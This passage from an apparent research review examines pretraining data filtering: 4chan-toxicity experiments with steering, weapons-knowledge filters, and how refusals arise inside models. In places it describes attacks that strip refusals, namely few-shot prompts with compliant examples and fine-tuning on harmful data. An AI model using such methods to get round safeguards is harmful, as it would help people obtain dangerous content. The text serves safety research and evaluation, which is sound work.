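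In an exception in the same data, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Linear edits to these facts worked only 44% of the time. So a model can recall a fact that its developers cannot easily change with a linear edit, and good recognition of toxicity would not guarantee good control of it.

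### What probes found in the language models

Li and colleagues next tested whether adding toxic text improved the OLMo-1B models' internal representation of toxicity. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen passages through a model trained on C4 alone and one trained with 25% 4chan text. For each of the 384 attention heads, they trained a linear probe on the head's last-token activations for four-fifths of the passages and tested it on the rest.

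Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The gain was small but uneven across heads, and this model had more heads with unusually high accuracy. This matters for control because the steering method changes only the most accurate heads.

The narrow confidence interval can make the result look more certain than it is. It treats the heads of two models as the sample, so it shows that these two models differ, but not how much the result would vary if they were retrained. The comparison also leaves out the model trained on 10% 4chan text, which later proved the easiest to control.

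In another test, the researchers fitted probes to whole layers, using a different set of labelled comments, and took the most accurate direction in each model. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to that direction, they judged about 6 to be toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the other model. The clean model's list includes "hate" and "fool", and the other's includes "stupid" and "worst". Both lists also contain names of groups, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second, so either direction may partly track who a text is about, as toxicity filters often do.

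The abstract of *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* describes toxicity as less entangled with other features in models trained on more toxic data. In the language models, however, the researchers measured only how well probes could detect toxicity, not entanglement. A probe can improve because the toxicity direction overlaps less with other features, or because the model picks up more cues to toxicity while the overlap stays the same.

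### Steering, prompting and later training

To test how well each model's toxicity could be controlled, Li and colleagues gave it 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. To check for side effects, they also measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary web text. A rise of 0.1 in loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about a tenth less probability.

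The main method of control is inference-time intervention, a form of steering. It selects the 30 attention heads that best separate toxic from harmless text and shifts their activations away from toxicity for every token the model generates. The researchers applied it at weak, medium and strong settings. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

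| Control | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
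| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any control, 4chan text made the models considerably more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text became less toxic than the clean model. Steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points and the clean model's by 5, and raised loss by almost the same small amount in both. The weakly steered 10% model was even less toxic than the strongly steered clean model (16.25 against 19.82) and predicted ordinary text much better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). It also outperformed two methods that label toxic text during pretraining.

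The 10% model's advantage was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. With medium steering, it scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, nearly tied with the clean model under strong steering, which scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. The 10% model had a clear lead only with weak steering. It scored 20.09, about the same as the clean model with medium steering, but its loss was 0.07 lower. If the steering directions came from the ToxiGen probes, the larger benefit on ToxiGen is not surprising, because the method would have been tuned to that kind of text.

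The losses fit the proposed explanation less well than the toxicity scores do. If 4chan text had moved toxicity away from other features, steering should have done less harm to the model's other abilities. Yet strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model by 0.61 and that of the clean model by 0.28. Medium steering also raised the 10% model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. This does not refute the explanation, because a given strength may not produce an equally large shift in the two models. But steering at the same nominal strength changed the 10% model more, in both toxicity and general fluency. Over most of the range of strengths, the reduction in toxicity was still worth the added loss.

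Prompting gave a modest advantage without increasing loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction to be respectful had no effect on the clean model's score but lowered the 10% model's by 21 points. This suggests that a model needs some exposure to toxic language to act on a request to avoid it, although these were small base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO are closer to what developers do. After fine-tuning, the 10% model was only 1.65 points less toxic than the clean one on ToxiGen. Fine-tuning had in effect removed little more than the toxicity that the 4chan text had added. After DPO, it was 11.4 points less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 16.7 points less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The gap may be larger after DPO because DPO trains on the difference between better and worse answers, so a model that already distinguishes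 abusive from civil text may learn more from each pair. Fine-tuning only gives the model good answers to imitate. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the preference data was not specifically about toxicity.

Toxic pretraining by itself did not protect the models against automatically generated adversarial prompts, but it gave a modest advantage when combined with strong steering.

### How much toxic text

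Steered toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 27.45 at 10%, 26.88 at 15% and 29.34 at 20%. The differences after fine-tuning were smaller but followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues regard 10% as the best share for their models and advise other developers to find their own by experiment.

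The toy network does not explain this reversal, because its rare features became less entangled as their data increased. A possible cause is the rising toxicity of the uncontrolled models. Each extra portion of 4chan text strengthens the tendency toward toxic output that steering has to overcome, while the improvement in the representation presumably tapers off.

Ordinary web text is a few percent toxic, so a developer who leaves it unfiltered is closer to this experiment's 5% mixture than to its 10% one. With 5% 4chan text, the ToxiGen score after fine-tuning was 38.40, less than a point below the clean model's. The advantage was substantial after DPO, when the ToxiGen score was 33.91, almost 5 points below the clean model's, and the RealToxicityPrompts score was 19.85, compared with 29.67 for the clean model. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of leaving web text unfiltered, because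 toxic web pages are seldom as concentrated as 4chan threads.

### How far to trust the result

The experiment is too narrow to support the paper's claim of a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. All the toxic text came from a single forum, 4chan, which differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and argumentative, and they reply to one another. Some of the gain could come from exposure to heated conversation of any kind, which resembles the test prompts more than ordinary web pages do. Adding the same amount of text from a civil forum would have checked this. Each training run took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so testing another mixture would have needed little extra compute.

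The models with more 4chan text had also trained on more text in total, up to 28% more. The comparison at equal token counts covered MMLU but not steering. The extra text is probably a minor problem. If it had made the models generally stronger, their loss on web text should have fallen, but with 10% 4chan text it was 0.02 higher. Their scores on the standard tests did not improve either.

The scoring is a more serious worry. Welbl and colleagues found that the Perspective API, which rated all the continuations, often flags harmless text from detoxified models. It may also make the opposite error and score a strongly steered model's text as harmless because the model has lost too much fluency to write coherent insults. The strongly steered 10% model has a ToxiGen score of 2.63 but a loss of 3.23, which means that it gives the correct next token little more than half the probability it did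 before steering. The results for weak steering and DPO are better evidence because those methods hardly changed the loss.

It is also unclear how the effect changes with model size. OLMo-1B is tiny by current standards, and these versions trained on less than a seventh of the text that Longpre and colleagues used. Merullo and colleagues found that the two larger models in their study needed fewer examples than OLMo-1B to form an editable representation of a fact. They caution that three models are too few for a conclusion, but if toxicity follows the same pattern, a large model might learn enough about it from the toxic text that a filter misses, and adding more would bring little benefit.

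Steering for toxicity does not always succeed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steering for the opposite purpose, to make OLMo-7B, a bigger relative of OLMo-1B, write undesirable text for training safety detectors. With all four steering methods, detectors trained on the steered toxic text did worse than detectors trained on text obtained by prompting. Steering was clearly better than prompting for two other concepts, sycophancy and unfaithfulness. These methods steered all the layers, so the results are only loosely comparable with those from steering a few chosen heads.

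### Do networks really mix unrelated concepts?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the view of neural networks from which the superposition account grew. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. He studied individual neurons, the units in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that, in one open language model, about 90% of these halves have a single main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

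Two other studies report similar results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's computation at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a larger model have a single or dominant function, though some mix unrelated functions.

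inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how simple this makes a model. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token, if predictions are to stay almost unchanged, rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. That is a disagreement about how many neurons take part, not about whether each one mixes concepts.

These findings remove one piece of support for the account. Li and colleagues cite neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as a common sign of superposition in language models, and such neurons now look much rarer. But superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which can happen even if every neuron responds to a single concept. A model's neurons all write to its residual stream, the running list of activations through which layers pass information to one another,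 and this stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference that arises because components communicate through this stream.

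The toy experiment measured entanglement in the residual stream, and the steering experiment changed the output of attention heads. Neither involved individual neurons, so the new findings don't support the account or rule it out.

Another plausible explanation is that toxic text helps a model form finer concepts. According to Cammarata, a network with limited capacity forms coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a small image model may have one neuron for all cars, while a larger model has separate neurons for different kinds. Similarly, a language model that has read little abuse might have one broad concept covering insults, swearing, anger and talk about minorities. Steering it away from that concept would suppress harmless angry or candid writing along with the abuse, and weak steering might not affect the abuse at all. With more toxic text, the model could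 separate insults from the rest.

The two explanations predict different side effects. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, steering a clean model should damage its writing on any subject. If the concept is too coarse, steering should damage writing on subjects close to abuse. A single loss figure for ordinary web text cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

The entanglement measure has the same limitation, since it counts overlap with anger the same as overlap with botany. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which related features share dimensions because the data links them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that overlap between features that tend to occur together can help a network represent them. If toxicity shared a direction with anger, it would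 count as highly entangled, even though the overlap might be efficient rather than a defect.

How well steering works is also weak evidence about how a concept is stored. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviors at four different strengths. In another test, he added together two directions that each produced one behavior, and the sum produced an unrelated third. The angles between directions therefore do not always predict how a network will respond to steering. The 10% model's lower toxicity under weak steering and DPO was measured directly, so it holds whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters for predicting whether filtering out other kinds of text, such as technical material on weapons, would leave a model equally hard to control.

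## Experiments that filter weapons knowledge

In the two main experiments on knowledge filters, researchers pretrained matched models with and without text on weapons-related science. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on weapons-related biology, and Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered models knew less about the subject and lost little else. Neither team tested whether these models could tell hazardous text from harmless text or learn to refuse hazardous requests. The results give only indirect evidence on those questions, mainly from a test in which the models could read the hazardous material.

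### The biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues built their word list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had identified as close to bioweapons research. They kept 6,178 terms. On a labelled test set, the list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. A random sample of the terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", so the list covers a good deal of ordinary medicine.

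In the milder versions of the filter, a classifier made the final decision on each flagged document, deleting any with more than about a 1% estimated chance of containing the targeted material. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to training compute.

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then, in an annealing stage, on 50 billion tokens of web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

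O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which models can score well without the relevant knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a cloze version, in which the model is never shown the four options together. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on this version too.

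| Filter in the main stage | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
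| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

In the cloze version, filtering brought the models to chance or within two points of it. In the multiple-choice version, it removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of the remaining margin probably doesn't reflect knowledge, because a model that can see the options can rule out implausible ones, and the researchers had removed only the questions that all three larger models guessed. When the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

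General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell by less than two points under every filter. The higher averages of some filtered models are not good evidence that filtering helps, because they come mostly from a test of predicting a passage's last word. The paper gives the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another.

The researchers also measured knowledge of harmless biology separately, using high-school and college questions. They left out virology because it overlaps so much with WMDP-Bio, which is understandable for a test of side effects. But the measure therefore misses the part of the retain domain closest to the hazard, where a model most needs to distinguish a student's question from a dangerous one.

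Another experiment suggests how much these scores depend on familiarity with a subject's vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into the annealing data. They expected this to suppress knowledge more than filtering alone, but it often raised scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that biology-like text, even when false, made the models more familiar with the subject's concepts and helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

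The filtered models also resisted retraining. They still scored below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous papers. Safeguards added after pretraining wore off much sooner. Resistance looks weaker in *DETER* (2026), which measured prediction loss. A medically filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss after further training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers.

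### Answering with the book open

A model that has not learned a subject may still be able to use a text about it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. The models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. From memory, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the abstract, they came near the unfiltered model's score, according to the team's announcement.

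So the filtered models could still understand weapons information in a prompt, even though they could no longer recall it. If a user pastes in a paper on how a virus became more transmissible and asks which mutation was responsible, a filtered model can probably answer. A model with web search can find the paper without the user's help. In these cases, safety depends on whether the model recognizes that the request is hazardous and declines it, or on some check outside the model.

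The test is easy, however. O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, although their published prompt asks for questions that need solid background knowledge. The filtered models' high scores suggest the questions needed little of it. Making a weapon would require finding many papers, judging which ones to trust and combining them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for information in the expert's field. The same may be true of models, but the paper says no direct test on large ones is known.

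O'Brien and colleagues scored only whether the answers were correct. A correct answer shows that a model understood the passage well enough to find a fact in it, but not whether the model could also tell that the passage was dangerous. They did not ask the models whether a passage was hazardous, fit a probe for hazard, or fine-tune the filtered models as classifiers. They also could not observe meaningful refusals, because none of these models had gone through instruction tuning or refusal training.

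The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a form of post-training that uses two sets of examples. On harmless text, it keeps the model's activations as they were. On hazardous text, it pushes them to right angles with their original values, which disrupts the model's processing of that text. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions, even though the answers were in the text they were given.

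Circuit breaking can work on a filtered model only if the model's activations differ between hazardous and harmless examples. It did work here, so the filter had apparently left enough of a signal for post-training to use. This suggests that filtering does not make a model much harder to control. But the signal may have been crude. A model could scramble every passage full of virology terms without representing danger, and it would then fail on a vaccine paper as badly as on a weapons paper. The open-book test contained no harmless virology, so it cannot show whether the model was responding to danger or only to virology terms. The protection was also fragile, since all the models answered well on the open-book test after the researchers trained them further on hazardous papers.

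O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the open-book result could benefit developers who keep their models' weights private. Such a developer could filter a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data, then give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version of the model with access to a database on that subject. The developer would then decide who may see the material, and the model would not have to recognize a hazard or refuse anyone.

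### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognizing harmful documents. They had no labelled documents for the test, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it that does not refuse wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. The best method, with an F1 score of 0.96, was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful CBRN content and ask it to flag documents that met it. This was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

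They also ran the two methods one after the other. The combined filter slightly raised the pretrained model's harmful knowledge, although its second stage had the best score on the synthetic documents. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. This suggests that a filter's accuracy on a test set is a poor predictor of how well it will keep harmful knowledge out of a model.

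At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of 33%, although 30.8 is only about 9% lower than 33.7. The difference comes from the treatment of guessing, since only the part of a score above the chance level of 25% can reflect knowledge. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points, which gives

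1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

This is the more sensible way to describe the effect, but it magnifies the uncertainty. If each score could be off by its full margin in either direction, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. This description can also hide how little the models knew to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means it knows about 8%.

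By the same formula, the biology filter that used the classifier only in annealing reduced knowledge by 50% on multiple choice and 84% on the cloze version. The two experiments used different models, corpora and questions, so the gap may not mean that one filter was better. Chen and colleagues do not report the size of their models or the share of text they removed.

To check for side effects, the researchers measured performance on MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, and the prediction of prose and code. None of these dropped significantly at the chosen threshold. The reported F1 scores are for the filters. The researchers did not test refusals or how well a model pretrained on the filtered text could recognize CBRN content.

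### Refusal rates in later models

Some later reports include refusals but lack the comparison needed to isolate a filter's effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data with the CBRN filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. On long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer.

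This shows that a developer can teach refusals to a model pretrained on filtered data, but not that a model lacking the relevant knowledge can learn them, because gpt-oss still had that knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of the data changes by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

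*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, which is a little too strong. The comparison tests the effect of halving the biology data, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filters. A model that sees half as many biology papers can still learn most of what they have in common, so halving is a much weaker intervention than the deletion O'Brien and colleagues carried out.

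The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a benchmark that tests both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they respond properly to harmless ones. The Beam model scored 64.6% on high-risk biological requests that it should refuse, second among 13 models, and responded as expected to 97.2% of harmless scientific questions. The 13 models differ in far more than their pretraining data, so the ranking can't be used to determine whether a filter helped or hurt.

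### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering seems to protect against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. They had in mind the 4chan experiment and a study in which Maini and colleagues found that filtering harmful text could leave a safety-trained model more open to some attacks. Both teams concluded that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to resist it. To reconcile this with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues propose that it holds for propensities but not for precise knowledge.

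They tested half of this proposal on two instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Only one had been pretrained on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests for whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, but much easier to corrupt with a few-shot attack, in which the prompt contains examples of harmful requests with compliant answers.

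This resembles the open-book result, in that the prompt supplied something the filter had kept out of pretraining. In the open-book test it was a fact, and in the few-shot attacks it was a pattern of behavior. That could explain why the filter didn't protect against few-shot attacks, but not why the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one.

The comparison between knowledge and propensities is flawed because O'Brien and colleagues judged the two kinds of filter by different standards. They judged the knowledge filter by whether a model could answer correctly, and the harmful-text filter by whether a safety-trained model would comply with harmful requests. Toxicity filters like those of Longpre and colleagues also look successful when judged only by what the pretrained model produces. Their problems appeared when researchers tested detection or tried to control the model afterwards.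 Knowledge filters might have the same drawbacks, but this experiment would not have revealed them, because O'Brien and colleagues did not give their biology models refusal training or test them on detection.

The hypothesis therefore explains less than it seems to. It explains well why a filter can make a model unable to help with a weapon, but the claim that a model has to understand harm to resist it is about recognition and refusal. Refusals matter less when the model can't help, but this doesn't show that they still work, and they matter again as soon as the user supplies a document containing the missing knowledge.

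Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviors. This claim combines two distinctions, knowledge versus behavior and broad versus narrow, which lead to different predictions about a narrow piece of knowledge, such as what makes one particular virus lethal. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that a filter can remove such knowledge. But if breadth is what matters, the model may work it out from related material that the filter left in place.

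The evidence Bengio and colleagues cite for the "narrower behaviors" includes a case of this kind. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains. In the 2025 study, researchers fitted a linear probe to Evo 2's activations, using 37 examples, and predicted the virulence of influenza A viruses 77% better than with Llama 3.1, a general language model. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 had picked up harmful knowledge despite the filter. Llama 3.1 is a weak baseline for a task about genetic sequences, and an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been a better one. Still, this is a failure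 to remove knowledge, which the hypothesis about propensities does not explain.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts entire scientific or engineering domains, where filtering has worked, with simple propensities and niche scientific topics, where it has not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also separates complex knowledge from simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The agreement among these reviews adds little to the original evidence because they rely largely on the same few experiments, and because Stephen Casper, who co-led the biology study with O'Brien, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and was the first author of *Open Technical Problems*.

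*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) seems more optimistic, crediting pretraining data engineering with building strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. But data engineering includes adding and rewriting text as well as filtering it.

That difference matters for propensities. Chen and colleagues had suggested that removing documents about deception and sabotage by AI systems might make a model less inclined to such behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers filtered text about AI and also added synthetic text that portrayed AI positively. With the positive text added, filtering brought only marginal improvements in most settings, which the researchers considered too small to justify the effort. This fits the idea that filtering is a weak tool for changing behavior,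 but the result doesn't show how well filtering works alone.

The effect of filtering on knowledge may also depend on model size. A more capable model might reconstruct deleted facts from the general science that remains, which *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question. The available evidence suggests the opposite trend. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the filtered domain more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. However, their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far too few to show how a leading model would behave.

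The missing experiment is to give refusal training to two models that differ only in whether a knowledge filter removed the hazardous subject, then test both on hazardous requests and similar harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run it without paying for pretraining. Rathi and Radford have run a version that used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) found that its models refused hazardous biology questions more selectively when they had also learned to answer them, which suggests that filtering out the knowledge might make refusals less selective.

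## What a refusal depends on inside a model

To refuse a request that was not in its refusal training, a model has to detect something that sets the request apart, which may be harm or just an unfamiliar subject. Interpretability studies, which examine a model's activations as well as its answers, suggest which of these detection abilities come from pretraining and could therefore be weakened by filtering. None of the studies below compared models trained with and without a knowledge filter, so they offer only indirect evidence about filtering.

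### Refusals before refusal training

Base models can refuse harmful requests, although until 2024 researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted the answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless ones, so the base models' refusals already depended on what the user asked for.

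Kissane and colleagues then tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the difference between their average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless instructions. Adding the chat version's direction to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B raised their refusal rates on harmful instructions above 88%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

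That mechanism may have come from other chatbots' output. Both models appeared after ChatGPT, whose refusals had by then spread across the web, and modern pretraining data often includes synthetic text. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its web text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions, but its refusals were blunt and brief, and its refusal direction transferred less well. Steering it with its own direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which it said it did not understand or could not help. Pythia 12B, pretrained on the Pile, refused only 13%. A model trained on text written by people therefore seems to learn that assistants sometimes decline, but it does not refuse as reliably as a trained chatbot.

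*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later found a bigger change in post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the chat version refused 98%, and the two versions had very different refusal directions. Adding the chat version's direction made the chat model refuse all of the harmless requests tested, while adding the base version's direction made it refuse only 8%. The base direction also transferred poorly in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the models in which the earlier study had found a shared mechanism. But adding the base Llama direction to a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning still made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

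The two results are compatible because the transfers ran in opposite directions. A base model can turn the chat model's signal into a refusal, so it already has some of the machinery for refusing. But the chat model may no longer rely on the signal that the base model used. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed where Llama 3.1 8B stores facts or how it represents whether a statement is true. If a model never learned the facts about a subject in pretraining, ordinary post-training is unlikely to make up for it.

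In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, some internal features respond to particular kinds of harm, mostly in text like that used for pretraining. They feed into more general features for harmful requests, which are active mainly in conversations with a user and lead to refusals. This suggests that pretraining teaches the model about many separate harms and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal. A knowledge filter could remove one of the inputs to the general features while leaving those features intact.

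Pretraining data affects how well refusal training works. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models pretrained on 25 different data mixtures. The choice of mixture explained about 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

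A model's refusal direction could represent harm itself or only the decision to decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

One study compared a model's activations on harmful instructions it had refused, harmless ones it had accepted, and its mistakes of both kinds. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful instructions that the model had accepted resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted instructions. Activations for harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless instructions at the first point and other refused instructions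 at the second. The activations thus seemed to track harmfulness at the first point and whether the model would refuse at the second.

This pattern alone does not prove that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Its activations at the end of the prompt might still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly in some cases. To check, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same steering made the model refuse the instruction when it appeared without the question. The refusal direction can therefore produce a refusal without changing the model's answer about harm.

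*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differed most in the late layers. There is also evidence that models can still recognize harm after they stop refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that had lost nearly all their refusals after further training on harmful data. Linear probes could still separate harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97. However, the researchers fitted new probes after the training, and these may have picked up differences in vocabulary.

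These results make it hard to tell from refusal rates how well a model recognizes harm. If a filtered model refuses less often than an unfiltered one, filtering may have weakened its ability to recognize harm, or only the link between recognizing harm and refusing. More refusal training might repair that link but may not supply missing knowledge of why something is dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. Suppose a filter removed text about only one category of harm, dangerous biology. If the same pattern holds for filtered subjects, refusal training on fraud and violence could teach the model how to refuse in general without teaching it to recognize a dangerous biology request.

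Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether exposure to harmful text during pretraining improves recognition in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text judged safe and introduced labelled or rewritten versions of harmful pages at different points. The earlier they introduced this material, the better a linear probe on the model's last layer separated safe from unsafe web text. The gain was slight unless the harmful text carried a special label. Such labels directly train a model to predict which text is harmful, so the result only weakly supports the idea that exposure alone is enough to improve recognition.

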